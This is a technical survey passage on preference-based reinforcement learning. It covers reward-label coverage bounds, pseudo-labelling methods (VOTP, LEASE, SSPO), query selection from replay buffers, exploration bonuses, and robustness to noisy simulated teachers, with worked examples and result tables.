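$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

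$C_r$ must be finite, which means that a reward that is nearly right on the labelled comparisons is also nearly right for the policy we want.

In the earlier walker example, one candidate reward is for speed and one is for posture, and the person cares about posture. If every labelled pair compares a fast, upright segment with a slow, stooped one, both rewards score the first segment higher by 1. The speed reward therefore makes no error on the labelled data, and the coefficient's denominator is 0. But the speed reward scores a slow, upright walk the same as a slow, stooped one, which is an error of 1. The coefficient for a slow, upright policy is therefore infinite, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. If a slow, upright segment replaces the fast, upright one in 1% of the pairs, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ and the coefficient falls to 10.

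Given coverage, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ their algorithm falls short of the target policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different rewards the model can express, and $\kappa$ reflects how little a label reveals when one trajectory is far better than the other. The labels needed grow with the square of $C_r$, so a coefficient of 10 takes a hundred times as many as a coefficient of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if trajectory rewards can differ by up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, which also enters as a square. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict a label budget, but it does identify what the budget depends on.

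A dataset can cover each step well but still cover whole trajectories poorly. Suppose the recorded behaviour picks the right action half the time at every step. The ratio for any one step is 2, but only one ten-step trajectory in 1,024 gets every action right. Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage can't guarantee efficient learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. This is a worst-case result, and the coefficient can be much smaller if the reward has a simple form, such as a linear function of a few features.

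All the data in these theorems are labelled. When the dynamics are unknown, the bound has a second term for errors in predicting the next state. Learning to predict the next state requires transitions but no preferences, so a large unlabelled dataset could shrink that term. It would not shrink the reward term without a further assumption that lets unlabelled behaviour substitute for labels. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that labelled pairs chosen uniformly at random have the same distribution as pairs from the whole dataset. A sample of ten pairs can still miss most kinds of behaviour.

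For the guarantee to hold, the algorithm must also allow for errors in the reward. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. This is hard to compute in general, and most practical methods, including the two below for robot control, train the policy on a single learned reward. The offline algorithm keeps the policy away from actions missing from the data, but it does not account for errors in the predicted rewards.

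### Matching clips by optimal transport

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* spreads ten labels over 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled pairs. The method, VOTP, uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one set of weights onto another.

Suppose two clips show a drawer opening, with three frames each. The drawer is open by 0, 5 and 10 centimetres in one clip and by 1, 4 and 9 centimetres in the other. Each frame has a weight of 1/3, and moving weight between two frames costs the difference in centimetres:

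| First clip | To 1 cm | To 4 cm | To 9 cm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From 0 cm | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| From 5 cm | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| From 10 cm | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The optimal plan follows the diagonal and has an average cost of 1. Swapping the first two matches would raise the cost to 3. Frame order doesn't affect the cost, so it would still be 1 if the second clip ran backwards and showed the drawer closing.

VOTP avoids this problem by matching whole clips instead of frames. S3D, a video model that other researchers had trained on instructional videos of people, turns each clip into one vector that can also reflect the direction of motion. VOTP measures how poorly two clips match by the distance between their vectors.

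Ten labelled pairs contain 20 segments, each with a weight of 1/20. VOTP takes one unlabelled pair at a time and assigns half the total weight to each of the pair's two clips. The optimal plan therefore sends each labelled segment to whichever clip it is relatively closer to, subject to an even split. VOTP uses a faster approximate solver, which can divide a segment's weight between the two clips. VOTP then checks whether the winners and losers of the labelled comparisons are matched to the unlabelled clips in the same order or the reverse, adds up the evidence, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1.

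With two unlabelled clips and no ties, VOTP's formula simplifies. Let $W$ be the share of the winners' weight that goes to clip A. The score in favour of clip A is

$$S = 2W-1.$$

If seven of the ten winners match clip A, only three of the losers do, because the split is even, and the score is 0.4. VOTP keeps a pseudo-label only if the score is far enough from zero. The threshold was between 0.35 and 0.45 on Meta-World and 0.15 or 0.2 on locomotion, where six of the ten winners matching the same clip is enough.

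This algebra, which is not in the paper, shows that it makes no difference which winner beat which loser. VOTP in effect sorts the labelled clips into a preferred group and a rejected group, as SARA does, and with only ten labels the resulting errors have little chance to average out. The even split also helps by making the comparison relative. If both unlabelled clips show failures, the better one can still be matched with more of the winners. That may be why VOTP beat three simpler rules that assigned labels by similarity alone.

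### Ten labels against no reward at all

The VOTP experiments used four locomotion datasets from D4RL and four Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and Meta-World scores are success rates. The averages here are calculated from the individual task results because a few of the printed averages don't match them.

| Reward used to train the policy | Locomotion | Meta-World |
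|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| Ten labels, with the scripted teacher also labelling the extra pairs | 92.4 | 73.1 |
| VOTP, ten labels | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| LiRE, ten labels | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| SURF, ten labels | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| Ten labels only | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| Zero everywhere | 50.4 | 51.4 |

LiRE arranges its feedback into a ranked list and uses no unlabelled data. It performed nearly as well as VOTP on Meta-World, so pseudo-labels aren't needed for much of the gain there over using ten ordinary labels.

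The last row is a control of the kind that Li and colleagues recommended. On Meta-World, a policy trained on a reward of zero succeeded 51% of the time. The reward model fitted to ten labels reached only 31%, which is lower than even the negated true reward, at 34%. SURF only matched the zero reward. VOTP's useful gain on Meta-World is therefore from 51% to 68%, not from 31%. The locomotion datasets are a better test, since the negated reward scored only 10 there.

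Without pseudo-labels, the policy needed 50 to 100 labels on locomotion tasks, and about 1,000 on Meta-World, to perform as well as one trained with the true reward. VOTP matched that performance with fewer labels on every dataset tested except one of the walker datasets. With ten labels, it scored 84% on opening a door, against 79% with the true reward, though that difference is within the variation between runs.

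The pseudo-labels agreed with the scripted teacher more than 90% of the time on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, where the task was to sweep an object into a hole, they agreed 67% of the time. The policy still succeeded in 58% of attempts there, about as often as one trained with the teacher's own labels for those pairs, while a policy trained with zero reward succeeded in 47%. A policy can apparently learn from labels that are wrong a third of the time, at least when the dataset already keeps it near useful behaviour.

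Human labels lowered the average score over seven datasets slightly, from 78.6 to 75.5. The largest drop was on a walker dataset, where the score fell from 108 to 91, below the 101 obtained with a reward of zero. A real robot arm trained with five labels plus pseudo-labels lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten when trained with the labels alone. Ten attempts are too few to establish that difference.

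Like ROVED and unlike SURF, VOTP uses a pretrained model. Video models generally worked better than image models. Changing the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled clips made little difference to the results. But if the video model doesn't capture a detail that people care about, such as how hard the arm grips, the transport plan can't reflect it.

### LEASE and imagined trajectories

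While VOTP labels pairs that already exist in the dataset, *LEASE* generates new ones with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It trains seven such models on the offline dataset, keeps the best five, and fits three reward models to 100 labelled pairs. During policy training, *LEASE* periodically runs the policy in the transition models to generate new trajectories. The reward models label pairs of these trajectories, a filter removes the doubtful pairs, and *LEASE* retrains the reward models on the original labelled pairs and the remaining generated ones.

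This approach takes its new trajectories from the policy being trained, so they cover the behaviour for which that policy needs accurate rewards. But both the states and the labels are guesses, and no teacher sees either.

The filter extends SURF's confidence threshold with a second test. It keeps a pair only if

$$\bar p > \kappa_p \quad\text{and}\quad \text{std}(p_1,p_2,p_3) < \kappa_\tau,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three models' probabilities for the favoured segment and $\bar p$ is their mean. The thresholds are 0.85 or 0.95 for confidence and 0.05 or 0.08 for spread. If the models predict 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, the mean is 0.86, which passes a threshold of 0.85. The standard deviation is 0.18, so the filter rejects the pair.

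On three tasks with a simulated hand, the filter raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%. Using confidence alone gave 86.0%. These improvements are small, and smaller than the percentages in the paper's text, which don't match its table.

### A bound on the reward model's error

LEASE comes with a bound on the reward model's expected cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

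$$\mathcal{L} \le \hat{\mathcal{L}} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the loss on the training pairs, $\eta$ is an upper limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels, and $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labelled and generated pairs. Generating more pairs shrinks the last term, which for $\delta=0.05$ falls from 0.41 with 100 pairs to 0.04 with 10,000.

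They don't shrink $\eta\,\Omega$, which can be large. If each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and segments have 50 steps, the loss on one pair can reach 100. With 12.6% of the pseudo-labels wrong, as in the test above, $\eta\,\Omega$ alone is 12.6. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at these values.

LEASE argues that the filter keeps $\Omega$ small because the model assigns its pseudo-labels a high probability. This is true of the loss on the pseudo-label. But when a pseudo-label is wrong, the loss on the true label rises with the model's confidence, from 1.9 at a confidence of 0.85 to 3.0 at 0.95.

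The bound also assumes that $\eta$, the error rate of the pseudo-labels, is known, but someone with 100 labels doesn't know it. A bound of this kind also needs the training pairs to come from the distribution on which the error is measured, whereas the generated pairs come from a changing policy inside an imperfect model. For these reasons, the theorem is most useful for identifying what can go wrong.

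### A hundred labels against two thousand

The LEASE experiments used human labels for the locomotion tasks and scripted labels for the hand tasks, with three runs per setting. Policies were trained with CQL and IQL, two standard offline algorithms. The results with 2,000 labels come from an earlier paper. Scores are on the D4RL scale. Each row shows an average over six datasets, again recalculated where the printed average doesn't match the individual scores.

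| Tasks | Algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Locomotion | CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 65.2 | 66.0 | 77.9 |
| Hand | CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Hand | IQL | 67.7 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The apparent twentyfold saving in labels in the top row depends largely on one walker dataset, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. On that dataset, the score rose from 78 to 99, with a standard deviation of 18 across the three runs. With IQL on locomotion, using 100 labels instead of 2,000 lowered the score by 13 points, and LEASE recovered less than one of them.

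The largest shortfalls were on hopper and cheetah datasets that include expert behaviour. On the hopper, IQL scored 94 with 2,000 labels, while LEASE scored 56, no better than with the 100 labels alone. The LEASE paper suggests that the narrow range of behaviour in these datasets also narrows the range of the generated pairs, which would be a coverage problem. On the cheetah, adding the generated pairs without the filter lowered the score from 59 to 55, while adding them with the filter gave a score of 60.

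Cutting LEASE's labels from 100 to 20 lowered its scores by less than a point on locomotion with CQL and by less than three points on the hand tasks with IQL. The paper attributes this to D4RL's rewards being simple enough to learn from a few labels. Another possibility is that the reward matters little on some of these datasets. A zero-reward control like VOTP's could test this.

### Language models and single responses

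*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* applies pseudo-labels to language models. Its method, SSPO, starts with a small set of response pairs, each labelled to show which response to the prompt was preferred. It adds a much larger set of single responses that were collected for ordinary fine-tuning and have no preference labels.

SSPO has no separate reward model. It trains the policy, which is the language model itself, directly, and computes the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the policy's own probabilities:

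$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length and $\beta$ is a scale factor. Raising a response's reward therefore means making the model more likely to write it.

A single response has no partner to beat, so SSPO compares it with a threshold $\delta$. It estimates how rewards are distributed among winning and losing responses in the labelled pairs, then picks the $\delta$ that minimises the expected share of mistakes:

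$$R(\delta)=P(\text{win})\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}p(r\mid\text{win})\,dr+P(\text{lose})\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p(r\mid\text{lose})\,dr.$$

Unpaired responses with rewards above a threshold $\delta$ become pseudo-winners, and those below it become pseudo-losers. Training treats each as if it had been compared with an imaginary response whose reward is exactly $\delta$. Some responses will be mislabelled if the rewards of winners and losers overlap. For example, if winners' and losers' rewards are normally distributed with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and both outcomes are equally likely, the best threshold is 0 and it puts 16% of responses on the wrong side.

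The margin that the paper's theorem requires between winners and losers depends on the number of pairs. With 611 pairs and equal spreads, the winners' and losers' averages must be about nine standard deviations apart for a 95% chance that one threshold separates every winner from every loser. The paper's plots show heavy overlap early in training, so the theorem doesn't justify the pseudo-labels at that stage.

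SSPO handles this by starting with all the weight on the labelled pairs and gradually shifting it to the pseudo-labels. The weight on the labelled pairs can fall as low as their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

SSPO applies one threshold to all prompts, but each labelled comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore contain no information about whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a poor answer to another. A correct answer in an unusual style may fall below the threshold, and a bland answer to an easy question may land above it, because the model assigns the bland answer a higher probability.

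### One per cent of UltraFeedback

The 611 pairs are 1% of UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. The extra responses came from UltraChat, which all the starting models had already trained on. The main measure was the length-adjusted share of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

With Mistral-7B, SSPO scored 26.7% using 1% of the data, while the best of six other methods scored 19.1% using 10%, or 6,113 pairs. The paper's headline claim is based on this result but doesn't hold for every model. With Llama3-8B, SSPO scored 14.8% using 1% of the data, while the rival method KTO scored 16.7% using 10%. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, SSPO with Mistral scored 7.7 out of 10 using 1% of the data, and the best rival scored 7.8 using 10%.

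Part of SSPO's advantage could come from extra training on well-written responses, whether or not the threshold sorts them correctly. Marking all the unpaired responses as winners would test this, similar to how Verma and colleagues treat all unqueried behaviour as good.

A small experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect it. The task was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. The SSPO team reversed half of the labels at random, so the labels contained no information about which word was better. With ten such pairs and 1,000 unpaired responses, SSPO still chose correctly 76% of the time, while three methods that used only the pairs got 57% to 59%. Unless that was luck, SSPO must have learned the answer from the unpaired responses rather than from the preferences.

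## How does the changing content of the replay buffer affect the reward model?

A replay buffer, unlike an offline dataset, grows with every step the agent takes. In PEBBLE, it starts with behaviour from the exploration phase. Each new version of the policy then adds its own behaviour, and the old behaviour stays. Late in a run, the buffer contains behaviour from many policies, most of them worse than the current one.

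### What a random pair contains

Suppose the agent has taken a million steps, and the last 50,000 come from something close to its current policy. A segment drawn uniformly from the buffer has a 5% chance of showing current behaviour. If an algorithm draws two segments independently, both are current in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pairs. Exactly one is current in 9.5% of pairs, and both are older in the other 90.25%. If SURF drew 1,000 unlabelled pairs at this point, only two or three would contain two current segments.

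The agent often needs comparisons between current segments, because a policy improves through small changes to what it already does. Overall accuracy can hide errors on these comparisons. Suppose the reward model ranks 5% of the older pairs wrongly, 15% of the mixed pairs and 40% of the current pairs. Its error rate on random pairs from the buffer is then 6%, so it looks 94% accurate even though it ranks current pairs only slightly better than chance.

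The labelled pairs have yet another distribution, because the sampling favours pairs on which the reward models disagreed, and the dataset keeps labels from every earlier session. After training, the model may be 99% confident about both a labelled pair and an unlabelled one, but only the labelled pair has a teacher's answer to support that confidence. The prediction for the unlabelled pair is an extrapolation, possibly to a kind of behaviour that the teacher never labelled because the ensemble agreed on it from the start. A confidence threshold such as SURF's can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

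The gap widens after the last query. On PEBBLE's simpler locomotion tasks, that query comes about 200,000 steps into the run, so no label covers behaviour from the remaining 800,000 steps.

### Query-policy misalignment

An ideal query is one whose answer would most improve the agent. Lee and colleagues note in the PEBBLE paper that finding it is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the updated policy might do. Ensemble disagreement is a substitute for selecting queries whose answers are likely to change the reward model, though such a change may not help the agent.

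Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labels are commonly wasted on behaviour outside the region the current policy visits. In their example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner region to the opposite corner, with eight labels on five-step segments. Random selection and ensemble disagreement both typically chose segments from outside the region the policy visited. The agent learned faster when the queries covered only its latest behaviour.

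They support the idea with a bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the critic's average error in estimating returns under that learned reward. The critic's average error relative to the true reward is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the value error. Reward errors in states the policy never visits don't enter the bound. However, the proof assumes that the distribution of visited states stays the same one step later, which is more accurate for a steady gait than for a journey across a square. The bound also covers only the critic's error in evaluating the current policy. Improving that policy requires estimating whether actions it rarely takes would be better.

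Their method, QPA, makes two main changes to PEBBLE. It draws query pairs at random from the last few trajectories, usually ten, and it trains the critic with hybrid experience replay, which takes half of each batch from the whole buffer and half from the same recent trajectories. On a locomotion task with 1,000-step episodes, ten trajectories are 5% of a 200,000-step buffer, and hybrid replay raises their share of the critic's batch to 52.5%. QPA returns to uniform replay when the feedback ends. It also crops each labelled pair in 20 different ways, and it uses a single reward model and no pseudo-labels.

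The table shows average final returns for locomotion and success rates for manipulation, over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Labels | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker Walk | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker Run | 100 | 832 | 234 | 400 | 468 |
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
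| Quadruped Run | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid Stand | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA had the highest mean of the three preference-based methods on every task and in six more tests with other label budgets. Many of these leads are uncertain. On Quadruped Walk, for example, QPA and PEBBLE both had a standard deviation of about 300. SURF did worse than PEBBLE on six of the nine tasks, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' results and suggests that the benefit of pseudo-labels depends on the setup.

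The ablations give more direct evidence about recency. Choosing recent queries alone improved PEBBLE, and adding hybrid replay improved it further. When Hu and colleagues instead took 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole buffer, performance fell on the locomotion tasks they tested. But the PEBBLE baseline already chose its queries from the last 100 trajectories, so the main comparison is between a short window and a longer one. On Door Open, QPA's window was 60 trajectories, so the comparison there is a weak test of recency.

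A window can also be too short. Hu and colleagues suspect that the pairs are then too similar for the model to learn much from them. They also distinguish exploration by the policy from exploration by the queries, and found that QPA needed the policy to explore, since removing soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions hurt QPA's performance.

### What recent labels leave out

A reward model trained on labels of recent behaviour may work well for the current agent but poorly for new ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simulated cheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but let the agent train for longer between labelling rounds, raising total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. The agent improved with longer training, but when they froze each reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch,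 the new agents did worse the longer the original agent had trained.

With the longer training, most of the labelled segments had high true rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this taught the reward model little about how to get from poor behaviour to good behaviour, which a new agent has to do first. They saw no significant effect of longer training in small environments with a table of states, so the result may not be general. Still, QPA's experiments don't test whether its reward model can train a new agent, because they score only the agent trained alongside the reward model.

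Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB^2*, make a related case against relying on one agent's latest behaviour. An agent that maximises the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips, which people find hard to compare and which may never include a better alternative. Their remedy is to train several policies at once and compare segments across them. One policy maximises the learned reward alone. Every other policy $i$ receives

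$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(i\mid s),$$

where the discriminator $q$ estimates which policy produced a state. With four policies, a state that all of them visit equally earns a bonus term of $\log 0.25=-1.39$, before weighting by $\lambda$. A state that the discriminator assigns to the right policy with probability 0.9 earns −0.11, so each policy gains by finding its own territory. A policy loses this term if its predicted return falls too far below that of the policy without it.

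Training each policy on a different reward model from an ensemble doesn't necessarily provide the same variety. In Driss and colleagues' navigation example, the reward models were very similar and the resulting paths overlapped. They report that such a population behaved much like QPA, and that their own method performed better when a simulated teacher made mistakes on similar clips. This favours broad behaviour, but it doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' finding about old clips, because several current policies can supply variety without showing the teacher clips of the agent's first attempts.

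### How a mistake can spread

The reward model influences the policy, the policy's trajectories fill the replay buffer, and the next queries and pseudo-labels come from that buffer. Suppose a walker sometimes dives forward and slides. The teacher would prefer steady walking but has not labelled any segment that contains a dive. The reward model happens to give each dive a summed reward of 6 and each walking segment a summed reward of 1, so it assigns a 99.3% probability to the dive being preferred.

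Suppose the reward model wrongly scores dives far above walking, and 5% of the segments in the replay buffer are dives while the rest are walking. Then 9.5% of random pairs contain one of each, and SURF gives all of them a pseudo-label favouring the dive. The policy trains on the same rewards, so it dives more often. Once dives fill half the buffer, half of all random pairs get a pseudo-label favouring the dive. That is about five times as many as before, although no teacher has judged a dive.

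Now the teacher compares a dive with a walk and prefers the walk. The gradient from this label has magnitude 0.993, while the gradient from each pseudo-label has magnitude 0.007 in the opposite direction. SURF averages the loss over labelled pairs and pseudo-labelled pairs separately. If the new label is one of 100, it contributes about 0.010 to the gradient on the reward gap, and the pseudo-labels together contribute about 0.003. The new label therefore outweighs the pseudo-labels and the gap shrinks. Once the gap falls below 4.6, these pairs no longer pass SURF's threshold of 0.99. With 1,000 labels in the dataset, the teacher would have to give four such answers to outweigh the pseudo-labels. This calculation ignores cropping, which strengthens the pseudo-labels, and the effect of other labels on the same weights.

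The teacher could therefore overrule the pseudo-labels fairly easily here, if asked to compare walking with diving. Ensemble disagreement won't select that pair if all the models overrate diving equally. QPA would probably find it while the agent still mixes the two behaviours, since half of its random pairs would contain one of each. But if the agent now only dives, every recent pair compares two dives, and the teacher can't say that walking is better. Pairing a recent segment with an older one would solve this. Driss and colleagues describe an earlier method, PPE, that mixes familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in its queries.

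This example is an argument rather than an experimental result, but there is evidence for parts of it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons. The models predicted new comparisons about as accurately as those they had trained on. But agents trained on the learned rewards performed badly, and the models scored their behaviour above that of agents trained on the true reward. The policies found behaviour that the models overrated, even though the models ranked existing behaviour correctly.

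In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the critic's value estimates on the cheetah task with the same policy's true discounted return. SURF's estimates were 32% too high, MRN's 25% and STAR's 7%. These figures are consistent with policies exploiting reward errors, but they don't separate that effect from other causes of overestimation. Preference comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level, and adding 0.1 to every step's reward raises long-run value estimates by 10 at $\gamma=0.99$ without making any action look better than another. Some of the apparent overestimation could come from such an offset unless the learned and true rewards are on the same scale.

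STAR limits the reward model's confidence and constrains the policy. It changes a label of 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the gap in predicted reward between two segments grows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6. STAR also trains a second, cautious critic using only the actions stored in the buffer, and penalises the policy for departing from the actions that critic rates highly. With 100 labels, the full method earned a return of 714 on the cheetah task, compared with 609 without the limit on confidence, 580 without the policy penalty and 492 without either. The penalty guards against actions that the buffer lacks, so it would do less about the dives, which are already in the buffer with high predicted rewards.

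### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

Another response is to have the agent seek out behaviour whose reward is still uncertain, so that the teacher can judge it. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RUNE, which adds a bonus to the predicted reward for disagreement among several reward models. Suppose three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one action and −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 for another. The means are 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.49. If the bonus is half the standard deviation, the first action scores 0.34 and the second 0.44, so the agent tries the second. The new behaviour helps the reward model only if the teacher labels some of it.

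Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extend this to planning. Their agent learns a model of the environment, imagines several courses of action and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+\lambda_r u^r_t+\lambda_d u^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar Q_H+\lambda_q u^q_H\big).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward, $\bar Q_H$ is the estimated return after the $H$ planned steps, and the $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that return. The agent takes the first planned action, then plans again. UBP2 also chooses its queries optimistically, favouring pairs from the whole buffer with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. That could catch an overrated dive, as long as the models' predictions for it differ. When the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy, so it doesn't keep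 collecting uncertain behaviour that nobody will judge.

On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over training, against 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. The ablations, with five runs per task, show which parts mattered:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| No bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
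| No optimistic queries | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The results in the last row are close to those of MRN and RUNE, so planning with a learned model did little on its own. Most of UBP2's advantage came from the data the agent collected and the pairs it asked about. But removing the bonus for reward uncertainty barely changed the average and improved the results on four of the ten tasks. Uncertainty about how the environment behaves was apparently a more useful guide to exploration, perhaps because it led the agent to new behaviour that it could then ask the teacher about through optimistic queries.

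UBP2 searches the whole buffer, while QPA uses only a short window of recent behaviour. The two may still often choose similar clips, because an improving agent's highest predicted rewards tend to come from what it did recently. Nabail and colleagues did not include QPA among their baselines, so their results don't show which way of choosing queries works better.

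## What happens when preferences are wrong, tied or missing?

A teacher can correct a mistaken pseudo-label only if the teacher's answer is right. Most of the experiments so far used a perfect scripted teacher, which never makes mistakes, hesitates or declines to answer. People do all three, and an algorithm that generates extra labels from their answers can also spread their mistakes.

### The B-Pref teachers

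In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues simulate imperfect teachers with one program. Given two segments, it first skips the pair if both true returns fall below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$. It calls the pair equal if the returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. Otherwise it prefers segment 1 with probability

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)},$$

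and finally reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$. Here $H$ is the segment length and $r$ the true reward. A larger $\beta$ makes the teacher more consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it weight the end of the clip more heavily. Each imperfect teacher changes one setting of the perfect one.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta\to\infty$ | Always picks the higher return |
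| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | Chooses at random, with the odds set by the gap in return |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | Calls close pairs equal |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over one segment. If a walker's total reward is 800 over 1,000 steps, the average for a 50-step segment is 40, so both thresholds are 4.

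Stoc, Mistake and Myopic make different kinds of errors. Stoc follows the same Bradley–Terry model that the reward loss assumes. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1, but only once in about 22,000 times when they differ by 10, so how often it errs on a pair shows how close the two segments are. Mistake errs 10% of the time even if one segment shows a fall and the other a perfect walk. A reward model that matches those frequencies gives every clear pair a gap of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, even if the true gap is 30. Myopic errs systematically because it gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment 65% of the weight. Asking again about the same pair produces the same answer, so extra labels don't average out the error.

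A teacher who answers "Equal" or skips a pair withholds information but doesn't give a false answer. An "Equal" label still shows that the two returns are close, while a skipped pair contributes nothing if the algorithm discards it.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Lee and colleagues tried softening each label from 1 to 0.95, but this made little difference for a walker trained on 500 labels from Mistake. This is unsurprising because a softened wrong label still ranks the wrong segment higher.

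### From one wrong label to 25

Suppose a teacher gives 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, and an algorithm accepts 300 pseudo-labels, 24 of them wrong. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 8.5% (34 in 400), so the training set looks cleaner.

Now suppose that nine of the teacher's ten mistakes concern behaviour that the teacher also judged correctly several times, so the correct labels outweigh them. The tenth mistake is the only label that compares normal walking with dragging one leg, and it wrongly marks dragging as better. The reward model fits this label and then predicts, with 99% confidence, that dragging is better in 24 similar unlabelled pairs. These predictions are used as labels, so all 25 labels for this comparison are now wrong. If the 24 errors had been independent and scattered over the 300 pairs, correct labels would probably have outweighed them too.

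When the teacher later gives three correct answers about leg-dragging, the training data already contains 25 wrong labels instead of one. SURF's pseudo-labels have only a weak effect on the reward model, so the three correct answers may still outweigh them, but in the meantime the agent trains on a reward for dragging its leg.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared SURF and other methods, including their own (also called RIME), under a teacher that reverses up to 30% of its answers. The table averages results over five error rates, with ten runs at each. The first three rows are returns and the rest are success rates.

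| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

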